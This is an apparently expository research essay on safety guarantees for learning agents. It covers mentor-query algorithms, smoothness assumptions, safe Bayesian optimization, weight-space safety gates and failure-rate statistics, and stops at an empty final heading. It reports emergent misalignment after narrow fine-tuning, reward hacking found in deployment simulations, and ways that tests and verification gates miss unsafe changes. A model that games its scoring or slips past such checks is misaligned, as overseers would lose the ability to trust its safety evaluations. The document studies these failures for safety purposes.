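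With a million rounds, L = 1, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. A wrong action adds an average risk of 0.0025%, and over all those rounds the risks add up to about 11, which leaves a survival probability of about 0.001%. The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections, the risks would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

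A Lipschitz constant as low as 1 doesn't protect an agent whose mentor has an arbitrarily complicated policy. A simple mentor policy isn't enough either without local generalization. If every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent must avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general, even for policy classes that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense.

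### Which policies an agent can learn

The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a limited class. One measure of such a class's complexity is its Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on any learner while some policy in the class still fits all the answers.

Suppose each policy calls a dose safe below some threshold between 0 and 1 and unsafe above it. The adversary asks about 0.5 and declares the learner wrong, whatever it answers. The threshold must then lie in one half of the interval, and the adversary asks about the midpoint of that half next. After twenty questions, the learner has made twenty mistakes, and every threshold in an interval about one millionth long is still consistent with the adversary's answers. The adversary can continue forever, so thresholds on a line have infinite Littlestone dimension. If the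 threshold can take only 1,024 values, the dimension is ten. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining policies then makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

A weaker measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of answers. For thresholds it is 1, because a single dose can be called safe or unsafe, but no policy in the class calls a lower dose unsafe and a higher one safe. A finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary can't choose exact situations. In smoothed analysis, the adversary chooses a distribution over situations instead, and no set of situations may get more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, an interval covering one millionth of the range gets a probability of at most 0.0001, so the halving strategy soon stops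 working.

"Smooth" here means only that the distribution of inputs is not too concentrated relative to a reference distribution. It may change completely from one round to the next, and the adversary may react to what the learner has done. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) modifies exponential weights for learners who don't know the reference distribution. But the condition can fail in practice. If thousands of people paste the same harmful prompt into a chatbot, that single input has a substantial probability, which violates the condition for every positive σ when the reference distribution is continuous.

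### When to ask

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm combines exponential weights with a rule for unfamiliar situations. It first replaces the class of possible mentor policies with a finite approximation. In randomly chosen rounds, the agent asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. In other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights. It takes that policy's action if the mentor has recommended the same action in a recorded situation close enough to the current one. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and records the answer.

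The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance rule limits the harm of each departure, because an action borrowed from a situation at distance r adds at most L · r to the risk. With the paper's settings, in one dimension and over a million rounds, the agent asks the mentor in a random tenth of the rounds and whenever the nearest suitable precedent is more than 0.0001 away.

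The theorem needs the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows. That class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations are σ-smooth. With d for the dimension, the expected regret is then of order

(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

without the σ in the Littlestone case. The number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from similar factors, so both the total excess risk and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension suffices against an adversary who picks exact situations, though they show that it does for some classes.

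The agent doesn't need to know L to run the algorithm, but anyone who wants a number from the bound does.

### Learning without resets

The 2024 model covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. An agent that keeps a robot switched off may satisfy it if the mentor is no safer than a switched-off robot. Plaut and colleagues left open the question of agents that must also earn rewards when some actions are irreversible and the agent is never reset. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) answered it in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with an algorithm whose regret and number of requests for help both grow more slowly than T.

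Here regret compares the agent's history with that of a mentor who starts in the same state but acts separately, so an agent that falls into Kosoy's trap in the first round has a regret of almost T. Local generalization now assumes that if the agent uses the mentor's action from state s′ in state s, the distribution of the next state differs from the one under the correct action by at most L‖s − s′‖ in total variation distance.

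The main step of the proof shows that if an agent's total excess risk of catastrophe is at most R for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, then its regret in rewards is at most (T + 1)R. A single mistake can lose the agent up to T later rewards, so sublinear regret in rewards depends on subconstant regret in risk, meaning that the total probability of mistakes goes to zero as T grows.

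The constants are explicit, so the bound can be calculated for an example. Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1, the mentor follows one of 1,024 thresholds, and there are 100 million rounds. The prescribed settings are a million random questions and a distance limit of 0.0001. The agent then proposes an action different from the mentor's at most 1,000 times on average, and each such error adds at most 0.0001 · L to the risk. The total excess risk is therefore at most 10% if L = 1, but if L = 10 the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. Unfamiliar states add on the order of 20,000 questions, so in total the agent asks in roughly one round out of a hundred.

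The bounds are much weaker when a state takes more numbers to describe, because the agent needs precedents throughout the state space. The table shows how many rounds it takes for the power of T in each bound to fall to 0.1, ignoring all other factors, including L and the dimension of the policy class.

| Numbers describing a state | 2024 algorithm, excess risk | 2024 algorithm, share of questions | 2025 algorithm, both |
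|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 10⁴² | 10²² |

At a billion decisions a day, 10²² rounds would take 27 billion years. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are only barely sublinear in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that data collected before deployment could replace many of the questions. Fewer precedents would also suffice if real states occupy only a small part of the space, which may be true but is a further assumption.

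### Similar situations that need opposite actions

The 2025 paper uses spots on X-ray images to show why local generalization can be plausible. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar cancer risks if they are otherwise alike, so advice about one should apply to the other.

Suppose instead that spots up to 3 mm are harmless, and that leaving a larger one untreated carries a 5% risk of death. A radiologist has told the agent to leave a 2.96 mm spot alone. The next patient's spot measures 3.02 mm, and the policy the agent has drawn proposes the same action. The earlier spot differs by only 0.06 mm, which is within the agent's distance limit of 0.1 mm, so the agent leaves the new spot untreated without asking. If risk rose by 0.1 percentage points per millimetre, this error would add at most 0.006 percentage points. With the jump at 3 mm, it adds five percentage points, and no finite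 L can bound how quickly risk changes there.

A contrary precedent wouldn't necessarily prevent the error. Even if the radiologist had ordered treatment for a 3.01 mm spot, that case wouldn't affect the distance rule, which uses only precedents for the proposed action. The algorithm would have to rule out the wrong policies through its weights, which it updates only after its random questions.

Plaut and colleagues reply that a good encoding of the situation would not treat such spots as similar. The agent doesn't need to construct this encoding or know L, as long as it can measure the distance to the nearest precedent. The reply is right about the theorem, but it again moves the difficulty into the measure of distance. A measure that places 2.96 mm far from 3.02 mm, but 2.86 mm close to 2.92 mm, already encodes that the correct action changes at 3 mm, which the agent was supposed to learn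 from the mentor. The paper compares perfect distances to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which it calls a major open problem.

For AI agents that work with text, the obvious distance measures look especially unreliable. A command that deletes a folder of old backups can differ by one character from a command that deletes the current ones, and a single "not" reverses an instruction. A learned representation may place such pairs far apart, but the theorem requires it to do so for every pair that matters.

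### Bayesian agents that ask for help

Several researchers have avoided using a formal measure of distance between situations by giving the agent a set of hypotheses about the world or the mentor. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. This approach requires the set of hypotheses to include the truth.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It then looks for the plan with the highest expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that plan. The agent lets a mentor act instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better than this plan, or if the plan's worst-case expected reward is zero.

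The guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event E, for instance the first release of a toxic gas. One of the agent's models matches the true world exactly until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, no observation can favour the true model over this one. If β is close enough to 1, the model stays in the set, and any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another plan or defers to the mentor. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even be able to recognise it.

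The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(c · w), where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is the relative weight of the pessimistic copy. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a limit of 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. The theorem also requires E to be simple enough to compute that the model class includes the copy. In the general setting, the agent is intractable, and Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually catches up with its mentor but give no rate. They compare the two from wherever the agent's own history has led, so the result has the same weakness as standard regret.

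Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply a similar caution to imitating a human demonstrator. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.5 each, the agent takes them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 and asks with probability 0.1. Events that would be sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts then remain unlikely when the agent acts, even if the environment is never reset. The main assumption is that the agent's models include the demonstrator's policy, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings.

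The method was tested in a simulated travel agency whose clients leave if the restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked an average of 487 times, and no client left. But if all of the roughly half a million models start with equal weight, the theorem only limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is no restriction on a run of this length. The bound on rare events has the same problem, so the theorems do not guarantee the good performance seen in this one small simulation.

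Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and an advisor. It takes an action on its own only if, under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded, the advisor might take that action too. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The agent can therefore become much better than its advisor. In an environment without traps, even an advisor who acts at random meets both conditions, and the agent still learns to act almost optimally. Plaut and colleagues' agents, by contrast, are guaranteed only to do nearly as well as their mentor.

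Kosoy's bound on the loss per step shrinks like the fourth root of 1 − γ, where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which the agent plans. With ten hypotheses, two actions, an advisor who is right at least a tenth of the time and ordinary errors that do little harm, the factor multiplying that root is about 86, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. The bound then becomes informative when the agent plans over about 55 million steps. The number of states and actions must also be finite, so the result doesn't cover an agent that never meets the same situation twice.

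## When nearby settings, tasks or weights are assumed to behave alike

The assumption of local generalization lets Plaut and colleagues' agents reuse a mentor's advice in similar situations. Engineers make comparable assumptions when they try new settings on a machine, give an agent new tasks or update a model's weights. Knowledge of the machine can sometimes justify the assumption for settings, but experiments give reasons to doubt it for tasks and weights.

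### Exploring outward from a safe setting

Suppose a doctor is tuning the current of a spinal cord stimulator and has to keep the patient's comfort above a minimum at every try. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues developed the SafeOpt algorithm for such problems in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), and tested it on spinal cord stimulation and movie recommendation.

SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that the doctor knows to be safe. After each test, it fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting x, based mostly on the results at similar settings. The lower bound on the true value f(x) is

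ℓ(x) = μ(x) − β · σ(x),

where a larger β means more caution. If h is the minimum and f has Lipschitz constant L, a new setting x′ counts as safe when some setting x already in the safe set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.

SafeOpt identifies the settings in the safe set that might be the best or might allow the set to grow, then tests the one whose result is most uncertain.

Suppose comfort runs from 0 to 10, the minimum is 4, and the patient reports 8 at 2 milliamps. Comfort actually stays at 8 up to 3 milliamps and then falls by 5 points per milliamp, so currents up to 3.8 are safe. Suppose also that the reports are exact and the algorithm always tries the highest current that counts as safe. With L = 5, it goes to 2.8, then 3.6, then 3.8, and stops. With L = 2, every current up to 4 milliamps counts as safe after the first report, so the algorithm tries 4, where comfort is 3, below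 the minimum. More tests between 2 and 3 milliamps wouldn't have shown that L was too low, because comfort is constant in that range.

### Guessing the norm

Real reports are noisy, so SafeOpt also needs a value for β that makes the lower bound trustworthy. The theory computes β from the noise and from a quantity called the norm of f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The kernel k(x, x′) is a formula for how closely the values at two settings should agree, usually scaled so that it equals 1 when the settings are identical. The norm ‖f‖ then measures how strongly f varies by the kernel's standards. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relies on a well-known continuity result, which for such a kernel is

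|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

This is a Lipschitz condition in which the norm replaces L and the square root replaces distance. If k(x, x′) = 0.98, the square root is 0.2, so the two values can differ by up to 2 if the norm is 10 and by up to 0.5 if it is 2.5.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of skipped this calculation and set β to a convenient number such as 2 or 3, which voids the guarantee. They also reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that gives an upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge.

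Their alternative, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to test next. To decide what is safe, it needs an upper bound on L and a limit E on the size of the noise. If a test at x gave the result y, then x′ is safe when

y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.

The proof is one line, because the true value is at least y − E at x and falls by at most L per unit of distance from x. If L and E are correct, the guarantee is certain rather than probable, however bad the Gaussian process is.

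Fiedler and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random functions, each with a norm of exactly 10, using 10,000 runs per function and 20 tests per run. Where SafeOpt used a norm bound, the tolerated chance of an unsafe test was 1% per run.

| Method | Runs unable to start exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
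| SafeOpt, norm guessed at 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed at 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

When the norm was guessed four times too low, more than one run in eight was unsafe on the worst function, even though the average failure rate of 0.86% looks acceptable. The worst function matters because the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and a doctor treating one patient faces only one function. Guessing high is safe, but at a norm of 20, two-thirds of the runs never started.

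LoSBO did best, but the experimenters knew the functions, so they could set L by measuring the steepest slope and adding 10%. A real user couldn't do this, so the results show how useful a correct L is but not whether one can be found in practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. That seems realistic for a motor controller, but much less so when the function measures a patient's comfort.

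Another approach is to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) does this and treats the norm as local, so that one steep region doesn't force caution everywhere. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical guarantees for the estimate and reports good results in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum. Fiedler and colleagues object that estimating a Lipschitz constant requires tests that already have to be safe, and the same objection seems to apply to estimating the norm.

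Newer work still makes this assumption. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown system, and its own assumptions include a known bound on the norm.

### From training tasks to new ones

A developer can't train an agent on every task that users will give it. Even if the agent does well on new tasks that resemble the old ones, its safe habits may not have carried over. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety is harder to carry over than the ability to do the task, because the safe way to do a task can change more from one task to another than the quickest way does.

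Their theorem is about a simple kind of machine. Its next state is A times the current state, plus B times the action, plus a disturbance. A task is a matrix Q that sets the cost of each deviation in the state, and a fixed matrix R sets the cost of actions. For each Q, control theory supplies a controller K_unsafe(Q) that is best if disturbances are random and average out to zero, and a controller K_safe(Q) that is best against the worst disturbance of limited total size. Writing Lip for the Lipschitz constant of each map from task to controller, the theorem is

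Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖² · ‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(K_unsafe).

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a state, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how closely the extremes of A, B and R align.

If the state is a single number and B = R = 1, then α = 1 and the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). At ‖A‖ = 0.01, the map to the safe controller is at least about 17 times as steep. But the theorem requires ‖A‖ to be below 0.26 in this example, and above 0.17 the factor is less than 1, so the inequality no longer shows that the safe map is steeper. A machine with a small ‖A‖ returns to rest almost immediately. Many machines have momentum and keep most of their state from one moment to the next, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also requires the matrices to be symmetric and commute with one another. When Slutzky and colleagues estimated the two constants numerically for systems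 with four-number states, the safe map was consistently steeper even when these conditions failed.

They then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. In the quadcopter experiment, a small neural network learned to fly a simulated drone to a target position. One safe teacher avoided banned zones, and another had trained against a force that pushed the drone in the worst possible direction. In the office experiment, a Llama model with about a billion parameters learned to handle customer records in a simulated browser. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety instructions, such as an instruction to warn the user about an invalid email address. The table gives the average distance between the agent's output and the teacher's. These distances are comparable only within each experiment.

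| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids banned zones | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Resists disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

More practice on the same tasks wouldn't have closed the gap in linear control. Even an agent that matched its teacher perfectly on the training tasks had an error of 1,266 on new tasks with the safe teacher, and 14 with the unsafe one. The effect was smaller for the language model, whose error grew by 57% on new tasks with the safe teacher and by 7% with the unsafe one.

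These figures measure an agent's departures from its teacher, and departing from a safe teacher can be harmless. Slutzky and colleagues chose this measure because safety requirements change how much reward is attainable, so comparing rewards would be misleading. They acknowledge that they studied only imitation, that the theorem covers disturbances but not banned zones, and that it uses the Lipschitz constant as a proxy for how hard it is to generalize.

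Still, the results are a good reason not to base a safety argument on a smoothness estimate from performance tests. If the safe map is ten times as steep, the training tasks have to be ten times closer together to keep the same error bound. A quadcopter's target has three coordinates, so that takes about 1,000 times as many tasks. Slutzky and colleagues suggest learning a description of tasks in which the safe behaviour changes more gradually, which again depends on finding the right measure of distance.

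### Small steps in weight space

After testing a model, a developer often fine-tunes it slightly and assumes that its risk has changed only slightly. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, write down what this requires. Let θ be the list of the model's weights and R(θ) its unsafe rate, the share of harmful requests for which it gives substantive help. If R has Lipschitz constant L in the region between the old weights and the new ones, then

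|R(θ_new) − R(θ_old)| ≤ L · ‖θ_new − θ_old‖.

Their training method limits the right-hand side by pulling the weights back towards their starting point at every step. With their settings, the total distance moved cannot exceed Γ/10 if no update direction is longer than Γ. But they didn't estimate Γ or L, so the bound has no numerical value, and they say it isn't a safety certificate.

One reason is that the bound applies equally to increases and decreases in the unsafe rate. The training was meant to make a model safer, and it lowered the unsafe rate on held-out prompts from 15.4% to 9.9%. Any valid bound must have allowed that drop of 5.5 percentage points, so it would also have allowed a rise of the same size.

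Whether a finite L exists depends on how the model picks its words. Suppose that for some harmful request the model gives a helpful opening a probability of 50.1% and a refusal 49.9%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option, so the model helps every time. A tiny update that swaps the two probabilities makes it refuse every time. With sampling, the same update lowers the chance of helping by only 0.2 percentage points. As Latif and colleagues note, the unsafe rate under sampling is smooth whenever the word probabilities are, but L can still be large. A long response is enough to make it large, since a shift of 0.01 percentage points in each word's distribution can add up to ten points over a thousand words.

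The inequality also assumes that people use the model in the same way before and after the update. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns written reasoning on or off without changing the weights, so the distance in weight space between the two modes is zero. When Latif and colleagues turned reasoning on, the share of unsafe final answers rose at all four model sizes, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters.

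A developer can avoid L by measuring how far the model's outputs, rather than its weights, have moved. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If its average over prompts is κ, the unsafe rate changes by at most √(κ/2). A κ of 0.02 allows a change of up to ten percentage points, and a limit of one point requires κ to be at most 0.0002. This bound needs no smoothness assumption, but it applies only to the kind of prompts used to measure κ. Latif and colleagues compared their method with one that penalises KL divergence during training. They computed the penalty with a safety instruction in the prompt, so a small value does not limit the change in ordinary chats without that instruction.

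### Accepting updates inside a ball

The same inequality underlies the gate in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, which accepts new weights only inside a ball around a verified model, with a radius equal to the safety margin divided by L. The paper argues that such a gate can limit unsafe acceptances and still accept many safe changes, which a classifier of changes cannot do. Suppose a classifier's scores for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and its false-acceptance rates over a million proposals may add up to at most 1. The best possible classifier would accept at most 87 out of a million safe changes on average. A gate whose ball contains half of the proposals would accept 500,000.

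That comparison counts accepted changes but ignores their size. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested both kinds of gate on a small neural controller with 240 weights. The classifiers judged random changes of about 0.01 per weight. The ball accepted about half of all changes 30 times smaller than that, but its chance of accepting a change as large as those the classifiers judged was below one in a million. The system can travel further by moving to the edge of a ball and drawing a new ball around the model there, but each new ball needs a fresh verification.

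The gate's guarantee depends on L. Scrivens derived provable upper bounds on L for controllers with up to 17,408 weights. At the largest size, the bound was 6,533, while an estimate from sampled changes was 8.5. Using the bound instead of the estimate makes the radius almost 800 times smaller. The proof also covers only a fixed list of start and target positions.

Estimating the margin and L gives a more useful radius but a weaker guarantee. In a simulated robot arm with obstacles, Scrivens estimated L at each new centre and divided the radius by 2.5 for safety. Four of five runs accepted no unsafe changes, but the fifth accepted six in 400 checks. If the margin and L had both been correct, the ball would have contained no unsafe changes, so at least one estimate must have been wrong.

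Scrivens also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The gate accepted steps inside the current ball without testing them, which is the purpose of the ball. When a step left the ball, the model had to pass a test of ten adversarial prompts, and a new ball began there. The model was tested at 42 steps and passed each time, while the other 158 steps went untested. The reported absence of safety violations therefore rests on those 42 tests.

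With 50 prompts instead of ten, the model failed 20 of 49 tests and finished with a score of 0.98, which counted as unsafe. Scrivens says the experiment was meant to validate the mechanism, not the test, but the choice of test also affects the mechanism. The radius in the ten-prompt run, 0.011, comes from a margin of 1.0. If a score of 0.98 is unsafe, a model with a perfect score has a margin of at most 0.02, and the same formula gives a radius of about 0.0002.

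### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Emergent misalignment is the clearest reason not to trust small updates. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that later researchers produced the effect with other training algorithms and objectives.

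This refutes the assumption that narrow training data guarantees a narrow change in behaviour. A developer who fine-tuned a model on code and then repeated only the coding tests would have missed most of the damage. The result is still consistent with the weight-distance inequality, which holds if L is finite and large enough.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one explanation from earlier work, in which models fine-tuned on different narrow data converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment. On this account, becoming broadly misaligned is a more stable, lower-loss way to fit the training data than learning to misbehave on one task alone.

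Random tests are very unlikely to find a similar direction in weight space, if there is one. The theory paper behind the ball gate includes a test on GPT-2, an early language model, with 147,456 adjustable weights. The test estimated L from 100 random directions, multiplied the result by five, and found that all 50 random changes inside the ball were safe. With that many weights, a random step typically has only 1/384 of its length along any given direction, and even the best aligned of 100 steps usually has less than 1%. If harm grew steeply along one direction and not at all along the others, the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 100, so multiplying it by five wouldn't be enough. Training, unlike random noise, can follow such a direction. The GPT-2 test would also have missed the harm because it counted a changed model as safe if it still predicted ordinary text reasonably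 well.

The spread of misalignment after narrow fine-tuning may be easier to understand from the model's internal activations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning using only its activations on each question beforehand. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar ways for training and evaluation prompts, and more so where their activations already overlapped. Questions that look unrelated to a person may therefore be close together in the model's activation space. This offers some hope of finding a distance measure under which misalignment varies gradually. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* questions whether existing explanations generalise, partly because they depend heavily on particular training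 datasets.

It is also unclear how suddenly misalignment appears during training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible abrupt shift in the model's internal representations that predicted when misalignment would begin. The representations drifted back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Misalignment did appear, but seemingly minor details of the training data had a large effect on it. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers evened out a superficial difference in the data without changing the data's meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

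The lack of an abrupt internal shift is only weak evidence that behaviour changes gradually. If the change is gradual, a developer could catch it early by testing intermediate versions of the model, provided the tests cover subjects far from the training data. The internal drift in these experiments would not have been a reliable warning.

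## Bounding rare failures from a finite number of tests

Scrivens's gate let a language model continue training whenever it passed a test of ten prompts. Ten clean tests are weak evidence that failures are rare, and statisticians can calculate a bound on the failure rate from them without assuming smoothness. But even after thousands of tests, such bounds are too loose to be useful for catastrophic failures. To get a tighter bound, a developer has to use prior evidence or extrapolate from near misses.

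### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and a developer tests it on n independent uses. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n. If it does pass them all, the developer can rule out any p that would have made this chance smaller than 5%. The largest remaining p satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a complication rate of 1%.

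| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | one in a million | 1 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 0.001 |

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have passed every test less than 5% of the time. If one test fails, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7.

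The rule holds however abruptly risk varies between situations, but each test must be an independent draw from the same source as the later uses. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 300 prompts in ten wordings each, and the model always passes or fails all ten wordings together. The tests then count as only 300, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can make reliability claims dangerously optimistic.

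OpenAI has tried to test models on conversations close to those they will handle after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. For new kinds of misaligned behaviour, they set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, which is also the bound the rule of three gives for 100,000 tests without a failure. A behaviour just below that rate would still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

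Their largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored during training. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how software tools behaved, and a larger sample would not have corrected it.

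### A billion hours without failure

Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which still gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of one over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether testing could show that software meets such a standard. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it survives another t hours is

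t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has even odds of running for the same length of time again. Before the observer can give it even odds of surviving another billion hours, they must watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once every 1.14 million years, so even 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one failure. Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't shorten testing enough. In one test program, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly along a straight line as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, removing 23 bugs would meet the limit, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

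Language models are easier to run in parallel, and a developer with enough computing power could run three billion test queries. Judging the answers is harder. An automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise 300,000 false alarms, and if it can't detect some kind of harm, no number of tests will reveal it.

Littlewood and Strigini argue, much as Parnas did, that engineers cannot gain extra confidence in software by testing it under exaggerated stress, as they can in other fields. A bridge that holds three times its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal one, because its behaviour changes continuously with the load. Programs fail on particular combinations of events rather than at high levels of some identifiable stress, so Littlewood and Strigini write that "continuity assumptions cannot be used in validating software". One solution is to design the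 surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on the software being extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which a plant's designers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

### How much prior evidence can add

The observer in this argument knows nothing about the program except its test record. A real assessor may also know how the program was built and how similar programs have performed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposed a formal treatment of such expert judgement. This work led to conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits those beliefs and uses the one least favourable to the system (*Demonstrating Software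 Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022).

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no faults, but has no opinion about how often it would fail if it had any. Before any tests, the worst-case chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 10%. After 3,000 clean tests, that chance is still 9.8%, because a system that fails six times in a million uses would probably pass all 3,000. After three million clean tests, it falls to 1.1%.

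With 3,000 tests, nearly all of the assurance comes from the initial 90%, which needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no other information should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would justify the 90%, but a project counts as a success here only if it achieved extreme reliability, and few methods have such a record.

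*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an earlier result that keeping a failure in the record and assuming the fix changed nothing is more conservative than restarting the count after the fix.

For a language model, 90% confidence in a failure rate of exactly zero would be hard to defend. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

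### Forecasting from near misses

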